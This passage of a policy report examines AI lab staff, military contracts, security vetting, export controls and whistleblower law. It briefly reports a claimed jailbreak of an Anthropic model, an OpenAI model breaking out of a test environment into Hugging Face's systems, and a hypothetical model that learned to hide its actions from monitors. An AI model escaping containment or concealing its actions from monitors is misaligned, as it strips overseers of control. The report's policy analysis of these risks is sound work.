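The company relies more on its technical safeguards. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only agreement rules out. The cloud-only limit would prevent some uses, such as running the model inside a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for another system to attack. Turner's first standard would cover that case because it applies to every part of a targeting system.

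For safety staff, the most important difference may be who controls the filters. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He saw no similar duty in the public parts of OpenAI's contract. A safety team at Google could decide that a model should refuse certain requests and then have to help a customer reverse that decision. A safety team at OpenAI could at least cite the contract to defend such a decision, if its managers were willing to use it.

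Bullock also warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine these assurances. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified terms. The comparison could change when more of either contract becomes public.

### Staff support and Anthropic's refusal

The letters from rival companies can hardly have caused Anthropic's refusal. Amodei announced it on 26 February, the day Turner began his campaign at Google, and the court brief came 11 days later. This support may have made the refusal easier to maintain by showing that some people Anthropic might want to hire sympathised with it. It also helped that people left ChatGPT for Claude, which gave Anthropic a commercial benefit to set against its lost government business.

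Much less is publicly known about pressure from Anthropic's own employees. Even without a petition, Amodei may have expected some of them to resign if he gave way, particularly since the company attracts people who worry about AI's dangers. But Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiations, so strong views among staff did not guarantee that every limit would survive. Internal messages from February might show how much staff opinion mattered. Until such evidence appears, the reasons Amodei gave remain the best explanation for why he kept the two red lines.

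The brief's effect on Anthropic's lawsuits is also uncertain. Judge Lin ruled in the company's favour on grounds that did not depend on the opinions of engineers at rival companies, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation despite support from across the industry.

### Effects on the Pentagon and the labs

The protests made some officials wary of Google. The New York Times reported on 18 March that people in the Pentagon were reluctant to rely on the company because it had abandoned Maven. A former official said that the court brief had added to these concerns and that some in the administration feared Google might back out again. Turner takes some credit for the hesitation, which is reasonable given how many signatures he collected. But Google signed its contract about six weeks later, so the protests at most delayed it.

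Such doubts can also harm the people who protest. If officials see an outspoken workforce as a business risk, managers who want government contracts have a reason to discourage staff from speaking up. Google closed many of its internal forums after Maven, and it negotiated the 2026 deal without telling most employees. A lab that gets used to keeping military contracts from its staff may also become less likely to hear from them about other dangers.

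Google did withdraw from one military project that year, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its proposal was among those that advanced, but on 11 February it told the government it was dropping out. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", although Bloomberg reported, based on records it had seen, that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

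The withdrawal came two weeks before Turner's petition, so that campaign could not have caused it. It may be a late result of the Maven protest, which led Google to adopt its AI principles and strengthened the case for reviewing military work. The official reason could also be wholly or partly true, since companies do abandon projects when they are short of people. If the ethics review was decisive, an established procedure stopped a weapons project before any public protest, while hundreds of signatures failed to stop a broader contract in late April. The drone contest was easier to review because its purpose was plainly military, whereas a general-purpose model on a classified network could be used to write supply orders or to choose targets.

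OpenAI's amendments are the clearest success, and a comparison with Google helps explain them. OpenAI announced its agreement and published excerpts within a day, so employees and customers could criticise particular sentences. Google's staff learned of their company's contract from the press, after it had been signed. ChatGPT's users could also leave easily, whereas a comparable boycott of Google would be harder to organise because it sells so many products. By late April, Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms.

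No lab cancelled a Pentagon contract because of the protests. The government had shown with Anthropic that it would punish a refusal, and only a few people are known to have resigned from OpenAI or Google over the deals. Turner thinks the outcome might have changed if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all refused, although he accepts that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. A joint refusal would have been harder to punish than Anthropic's alone. But each company would have had to trust its rivals to turn down the same business, and OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

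### The union drive at DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London have turned to unionising as a more lasting form of pressure. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of its British DeepMind staff. The move had the support of 98% of DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union, according to Fortune (2026), but there had been no vote of all staff. On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

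The talks did not produce an agreement. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official said that managers had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED.

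By 1 December employees were expecting to vote soon. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says the union would represent 1,200 staff, while WIRED reported about 1,000. The organisers want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse on ethical grounds to work on projects such as technology for automated killing or indiscriminate surveillance.

Laura Nolan, the former Google engineer, thought one weakness of earlier protests was that technology workers had never organised effectively. A union would address that. Unlike the signatories of a letter, it could keep negotiating after press interest faded, and the company would have to deal with it. But the unions formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, so they might win recognition without gaining a right to refuse military work. Even that right would not cancel a contract, because Google could assign the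 work to employees who do not object or to its many staff outside Britain.

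## How does security vetting change who works on frontier models?

The employees who protested at Google and OpenAI could choose whether to stay, but the government makes that decision for some of their colleagues. US rules can bar people from access to frontier models, the most capable AI models, because of their citizenship, their relatives abroad or an unfinished background check. Some of the people most likely to be affected work on safety.

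### Security clearances

An engineer cannot apply for a security clearance on her own. At a private company the process has five steps:

1. Sponsorship. The company needs a clearance of its own and work that requires access to classified information. It then nominates the employees who will do that work.
2. Questionnaire. The candidate lists past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign travel and contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record on a long government form, Standard Form 86.
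3. Investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks the answers against official records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators usually also interview the candidate and people who know her.
4. Decision. Officials judge the results against the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, personal conduct, outside activities and the handling of protected information, among other subjects.
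5. Continuous vetting. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as she holds the clearance. They replaced reviews every five or ten years.

Most cases can't be settled by a single guideline. If an engineer is an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai, officials would ask whether the Chinese government could pressure her through them, and would weigh that risk against her ties to the United States. But under SEAD-4, they must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so she could fail the vetting even if she is entirely loyal.

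In late 2024 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, not counting the slowest tenth of cases. That is a long time at a lab that may release several models in a year. Some candidates can start earlier on an interim clearance.

Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. The government occasionally lets a foreigner with rare skills see particular information, but never Top Secret material. When a lab moves safety work onto classified networks, most of its foreign staff therefore cannot do it.

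### Export controls on employees

Export controls affect many more employees, because they cover unclassified technology. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, a company that gives a foreign person in the United States access to controlled technology or source code makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. Showing a controlled design to an Indian colleague in San Francisco therefore counts as sending it to India. U.S. citizens, green-card holders and refugees are not foreign persons under these rules.

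Companies in other industries have dealt with rules on foreign employees' access to controlled technology for decades. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, explains how AI labs could do the same. A company first works out which of its technology the rules control and which employees are foreign persons. It then writes a technology control plan, which sets out who may access the controlled technology and how. The Commerce Department expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

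An aerospace company can record who opened a file of drawings, but AI labs would need a different kind of access log because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

If a foreign employee's job requires controlled technology, the lab checks whether an exception applies, such as those for nationals of partner countries. If none does, it applies for a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for signs that the person might pass the technology on. While it waits for an answer, the lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work. The government can make approval depend on the safeguards in the lab's technology control plan.

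The State Department runs a stricter system for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always predict which of the two systems will apply to a model's answer.

### The June 2026 order

Until June 2026, labs mainly had to determine whether a particular piece of information was controlled. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to whole models. According to Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to provide either of its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that restricted its hacking abilities.

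An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic had not. The official said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. But it obeyed the order, which also covered its own foreign employees. Because it could not screen users by nationality, it switched off both models for every customer.

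The order could also have restricted employees at Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a deemed export could occur if a company's foreign staff used an internal tool that passed their requests to a controlled model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that a blunt restriction could divide security teams and slow repairs to software flaws.

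The government relaxed the controls in stages. It first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, DW reported. On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, "including deemed export", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

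For 18 days, the government barred Anthropic's foreign employees from a model whose safeguards it considered faulty. If any of them had built or tested those safeguards, Anthropic had fewer experts available to investigate the fault. The argument for the order is that as few people as possible should have access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities until someone has fixed it. That is a reasonable argument for suspending customers' access, but a much weaker one for barring employees who had already worked with the model for months and whose help Anthropic might need to fix it.

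Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish", but speculated that safety-minded employees at Anthropic might welcome it because it could slow AI development (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Nobody has published evidence of what those employees thought.

The government lifted the controls only for those two models, so labs still have to plan for another such order. Just Security cites reporting by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring all foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected.

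### Help with vetting

A week before the order, President Trump had signed a memorandum that took a different approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The kinds of help it listed included "assisting with personnel vetting".

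The government has information that a company lacks, such as intelligence that a job candidate's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. Government vetting could also get around a disclosure rule in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate, get written permission and provide a copy of the report on request. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that no employer should share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation about access.

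The memorandum does not specify what standard the government would apply, whether employees would learn the result or whether they could appeal. An employee could hardly correct a mistake in a report she never saw. Rotblat could rebut the file against him at Los Alamos only because the security officer showed it to Rotblat's superior.

### Why evaluators are most exposed

Before releasing a model, labs test whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or break into computer systems. Evaluators ask it for the kind of help a terrorist or hacker might want. They often use an unreleased version with fewer safeguards, because they need to know the most harmful things it can do.

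If the model refuses or makes mistakes, it releases little or no controlled information. If it gives a correct and detailed answer that goes beyond published material, the answer may be controlled technology, in which case a foreign evaluator who reads it has received a deemed export. The legal risk is greatest when the test finds a real danger. The lab cannot be sure beforehand whether an answer will be controlled, because the test is meant to find out what the model will say.

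Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude some staff, particularly Chinese nationals, from certain weapons evaluations, but not from working with models generally. Researchers who test whether a model deceives its users are less likely to be excluded, because their tests rarely require weapons information. An order like the one in June would not distinguish between these two kinds of research.

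A hypothetical team of 20 evaluators shows how much the choice of vetting rule matters. The team has eight US citizens, three green card holders, six nationals of partner countries and three Chinese nationals.

| Rule | Who could do the evaluation | Evaluators available |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Everyone | 20 |
| Export screening for weapons evaluations only | Everyone except the Chinese nationals, once the others have any licences they need | 17 |
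| Order covering the whole model, as in June 2026 | Citizens and green-card holders, on the usual definition of a foreign person | 11 |
| Classified evaluation | Citizens who obtain a clearance | At most 8 |

Excluding people through vetting matters more if they have rare skills. A team can replace one of several programmers, but it may have only one virologist who can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. A smaller team also has fewer people to question a colleague's conclusion that a model is safe.

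As of July 2023, about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate cited by Just Security. Far fewer would count as foreign persons under the export rules, because the figure includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied overseas. Labs do not publish their own numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many evaluators a new order would remove.

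### The arrest at OpenAI

A criminal case in October 2026 made the risk from insiders much more prominent. OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September and called in the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but not with espionage. No court has decided whether he is guilty.

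According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), prosecutors allege that the engineer had dozens of recordings of meetings, including one with representatives of a foreign government, and was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly taken source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

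A judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, then approved his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to assume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

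Even if true, the allegations offer little support for screening by nationality. Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. The deemed-export rules would therefore have treated him much like a citizen. A review of his foreign contacts might have raised questions, and better physical security might have helped in the conference room, which had no camera when someone installed the device.

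Many people nevertheless drew conclusions about foreigners. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued again that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Advocacy groups called foreign staff at AI companies a threat to national security (Casiano, 2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*). Security researchers mostly wanted a narrower change that would tighten control over which employees can reach sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*). Labs were also hiring people from US intelligence agencies to help resist foreign spies.

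OpenAI employees discussed on Slack whether the Trump administration might now press the company not to hire foreign nationals, according to two employees who spoke to The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Their worry had some basis, because in March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns. A lab that wants defence contracts could quietly hire fewer Chinese researchers in response, even if no law required it to, and outsiders would find the change very hard to detect.

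### Strict or graded vetting

The case for strict vetting is that model theft is irreversible and that insiders do steal. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's monitoring and train away its refusals, which could undo years of safety work. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China.

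Coercion is harder to vet for than disloyalty, because a government can threaten the relatives of a researcher who has no wish to spy. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires Chinese citizens to assist the intelligence services. On this argument, even an accurate judgement of a researcher's character is not enough, and the only sure protection is to deny anyone a hostile state can reach access to the most valuable models.

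But foreign governments also recruit Americans. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee convicted in 2022 of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen. Theodore Hall, who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, was born in New York. A rule based on citizenship would have missed both and would exclude many people who pose no threat.

Just Security proposes vetting lab employees according to the damage they could do. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a check against government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would also face questions about regular travel, business interests and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would go through something close to the SEAD-4 process, followed by continuous vetting.

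Graded vetting seems better than a ban because it puts the heaviest checks on the few people who could do the most harm. It could also let a Chinese researcher with no worrying contacts keep most of her work. But checking for contacts abroad is partly a check on where someone comes from, since an immigrant who phones her mother every week will have more to explain than a colleague whose family lives in the US. Graded vetting would also do little about the current ban on military technology licences for Chinese nationals, which only the government can relax.

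Both approaches must also cope with the rarity of spies. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, illustrated the problem in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a lie-detector test that was more accurate than it thought realistic. Set to catch eight of the spies, the test would also flag 1,598 innocent people:

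8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5% of those flagged would be spies

A more lenient setting would flag only 39 innocent people but catch just two of the ten spies. Background checks use different evidence, but the same arithmetic applies. If a lab dismisses everyone who comes under suspicion, nearly all of the people it dismisses will be innocent. It can reduce the harm by investigating further before it dismisses anyone.

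### Wen Ho Lee and the weapons laboratories

The Council was studying lie detectors partly because of the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999 amid suspicions that China had stolen the design of an American warhead. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information, none of them espionage, and he spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count. The judge, James Parker, apologised for the way the government had detained him.

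The case affected recruitment. Two Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott the national laboratories. In July 2000, James Glanz reported in The New York Times that Asian and Asian American scientists were staying away from jobs at the weapons laboratories, particularly Los Alamos. Asian American employees had already told a Department of Energy task force that colleagues and managers now doubted their loyalty.

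The Lee case cannot explain all of the decline. Congress had also restricted visits by foreign scientists, the department was introducing lie-detector tests, and technology companies were hiring aggressively during the dot-com boom. But those who called for a boycott gave Lee's treatment as their reason. The case also deterred American citizens, who were not excluded by any nationality rule but expected to come under suspicion because of their ancestry.

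### The China Initiative

There are better numbers on the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to combat economic espionage. Many of its cases came to concern university scientists accused of hiding ties to China. Several collapsed, including the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, which prosecutors brought in January 2021 and dropped a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022, acknowledging that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

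Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and many who had thought about leaving may not leave.

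Actual departures also increased. Researchers at Stanford University tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their publications. The number leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and they estimated that departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. Departures had already been growing for years, though, and the later figures overlap with the pandemic, tighter visa rules and generous Chinese offers of laboratories and funding. The Initiative probably caused only some of the increase.

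Most of these scientists worked at universities, where pay is lower than at AI labs and a Chinese university may offer comparable work. A researcher at a frontier lab would give up more by leaving, including access to computing power that few Chinese companies can match. When the Commerce Department issued its order in June 2026, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go home (Kahn). No public count exists to test his prediction, and the order may have ended too soon to have much effect.

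A lab's own policies can also drive employees away, even when they apply only to customers. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. He wrote that about 40% of his reason was disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an adversarial nation when it tightened its rules on Chinese-owned customers. He believed most of his colleagues disagreed with those statements too. This is only one case, and his departure was partly a protest and partly an ordinary move to a rival.

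### China's travel limits

China has reportedly restricted its AI staff more directly. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. Those who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported soon after that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had handed in their passports and could not travel abroad freely.

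Unlike the American rules, which limit foreigners' access to technology, the Chinese measures limit travel by the country's own citizens. In Hirschman's terms, China is restricting exit, which may lead employees to complain more but gives managers less reason to listen. Travel limits also reduce informal contact between safety researchers, such as the Pugwash conferences provided for scientists during the Cold War.

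American restrictions and Chinese passport controls partly work against each other. The restrictions give Chinese researchers a reason to go home, but the prospect of losing their passports there discourages them from returning. Neither government gains if they leave AI research for finance, though a rival lab in London or Toronto might gain by hiring them.

### Effects on safety culture

The studies recorded how many people left or what scientists said they feared, and the Los Alamos reports covered recruitment. None of this research measured safety culture, and there appears to be no study of whether vetting makes people at an AI lab more or less likely to report a danger.

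Vetting and monitoring may do some harm. A foreign employee on a temporary H-1B work visa usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country if her employer dismisses her, so she already risks more than a citizen by annoying a manager. She may become even more cautious if she thinks someone is reviewing her loyalty. Logging every question she asks a model could discourage her from investigating a strange result that nobody assigned to her. But good logs make it easier to reconstruct an accident, and staff might speak more freely in meetings if they trusted that nobody was secretly recording them.

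Anthropic could test part of this with its own records from June 2026. It could compare how often foreign employees and citizens raised safety concerns in the months before and after the order. Suppose foreign employees went from 12 reports per 100 people to 8, while citizens went from 12 to 11. The extra fall of three reports per 100 would suggest that the order had made foreign staff less likely to raise concerns. The company would need to exclude the kinds of reports that people could no longer make after losing access to the models, and check whether the two groups did similar work.

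## What protects a lab employee who reports a danger?

Employees are more likely to report a danger if the company cannot fire or sue them for it. In the United States, their protection often depends on whether the danger is illegal. Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry rather than through a single law, including in nuclear power in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that private-sector protections generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. A separate federal law covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees.

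This suits AI badly, because many of its most serious dangers involve no violation of the law. If an engineer discovers that her company's next model could help a novice make a toxin, and no statute forbids releasing it, she has no violation to report. Most states have the same gap. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only exception, but Illinois's general Whistleblower Act also protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger.

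Much of the published analysis of these laws comes from people who campaign for stronger ones. Karl Koch, for example, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises employees of frontier labs. Readers can easily check these campaigners' interpretations of the statutes, but not their accounts of disputes inside companies.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from ever criticising the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreement's terms. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered him little protection.

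In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged in a letter that OpenAI's agreements made staff get approval before telling federal agencies anything and give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC was a useful place to complain because its Rule 21F-17 lets it punish a company for imposing a silencing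 agreement, even if nobody stays silent because of it. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so it is an awkward place to report a dangerous model.

### The current rules

California, Illinois and the European Union have since adopted whistleblower rules specifically for AI, but New York has not. An early version of its RAISE Act banned retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no such ban, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

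| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Remedies for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee with power to investigate or correct the problem | Court orders against the employer, legal fees, and remedies under other state laws |
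| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Illegal acts, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, usually the supervisor first | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, AI law (from January 2027) and general Whistleblower Act | The same safety staff as in California under the AI law, and all employees under the general act | The same matters as in California, plus any substantial and specific danger under the general act | State agencies, federal authorities or managers | Mainly those in the general act |
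| EU, AI Act and whistleblower directive (since August 2026) | Anyone with a professional relationship to the company under EU law | Violations of the AI Act | The company, the EU's AI Office or national authorities | Set by each member state |
| US federal bill, S. 1792 (not law as of August 2026) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could allow theft of the technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | The attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

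The EU protects only reports of illegal acts, but its AI Act makes more dangers illegal. For example, Article 55 of the act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so an employee could report that such a model is inadequately protected. People can report anonymously, in any official EU language, through an online tool run by the AI Office. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they should hear back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, about what the office has done.

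Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law goes further on whistleblowers than the other states' AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a clause to the state's general Whistleblower Act that protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. Neighbouring clauses list who may receive a report, but this one does not. It might therefore protect an employee who goes to a journalist, although a court could read it more narrowly.

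### The criticism of California's law

SB 53 is the most important of the state laws because most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged that the last amendments had appeared only late the previous week, so some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill.

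The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports the complaint about eligibility. It limits the new protections to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most engineers. At a lab with 4,000 employees, 200 might qualify. An engineer who trains models and notices that one has learned to hide its actions from the company's monitors may not be covered, because studying that risk is not her job.

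The danger must also be a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had predicted that break-in might not have qualified for protection unless she had reason to expect far more damage.

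Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They could reply that SB 53 leaves California's older whistleblower law in place for employees its own protections don't cover. The older law lets any employee report that a company has broken the law, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a lab's framework promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the lab skips the test, even an employee outside the safety team can report the violation.

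This works well for broken promises, but not for dangers the company never promised to prevent. A lab can also limit what its staff can report by writing a vaguer framework. If it weakens an existing framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders at least have a chance to notice.

Once an eligible employee is in court, SB 53 protects her better than New York's law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. Under SB 53, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. New York's law protects many more people, but it does not shift the burden of proof in this way. It also allows a court to make an employee pay the employer's legal fees if her case had no basis.

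### Exceptions for government work

The AI laws in California and Illinois are least useful to staff who worry about military work. Both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who thinks the Pentagon is using a model recklessly but legally cannot rely on the clause about danger. Under an "any lawful use" contract, this exclusion could cover nearly everything the military does with the model.

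SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A confidentiality clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore override an employee's right to tell the state attorney general about a fault, even if the work is unclassified. Reports containing classified information must go through separate channels, such as inspectors general.

New York's general whistleblower law has no exception for federal activity. An engineer there could argue that an unreliable targeting system poses a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It is unclear whether a court would agree if the people in danger were abroad.

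### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections. Congress had not passed the Act by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment as its best chance of a vote.

The bill would help staff at labs that work with governments because it covers dangers to national security as well as to public health and safety, and would let them report these dangers directly to Congress. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts or compulsory private arbitration to take these rights away.

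But the bill's central clause protects a report about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than a report about the danger itself, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If a researcher warned that a model's safeguards were faulty, and the company held two meetings about it and then released the model unchanged, the company could fire her and argue that the meetings were an appropriate response, so her report was never protected. The bill does not define "appropriate", and courts might take years to settle what it means. This is the advocates' strongest criticism, and Congress could address it by deleting a few words.

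The bill would also leave out people who test models for independent organisations that the lab does not pay. They may see the same evidence as employees, and the lab can withdraw their access if it dislikes what they find.

The bill may also undercompensate employees who hold equity, which it does not expressly mention. If an engineer on a $400,000 salary spent six months out of work, double back pay would give her $400,000 plus interest, far less than the $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo risked. She might recover her shares as damages, but Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell without the company's help, so managers can put pressure on staff without firing anyone.

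Foreign employees would face a further risk, because the bill does not specifically forbid employers from using a worker's visa to retaliate. In New York, threatening to report an employee to the immigration authorities already counts as retaliation. Even that rule would not give a worker more time to find another visa sponsor after losing her job.

### Reporting inside the labs

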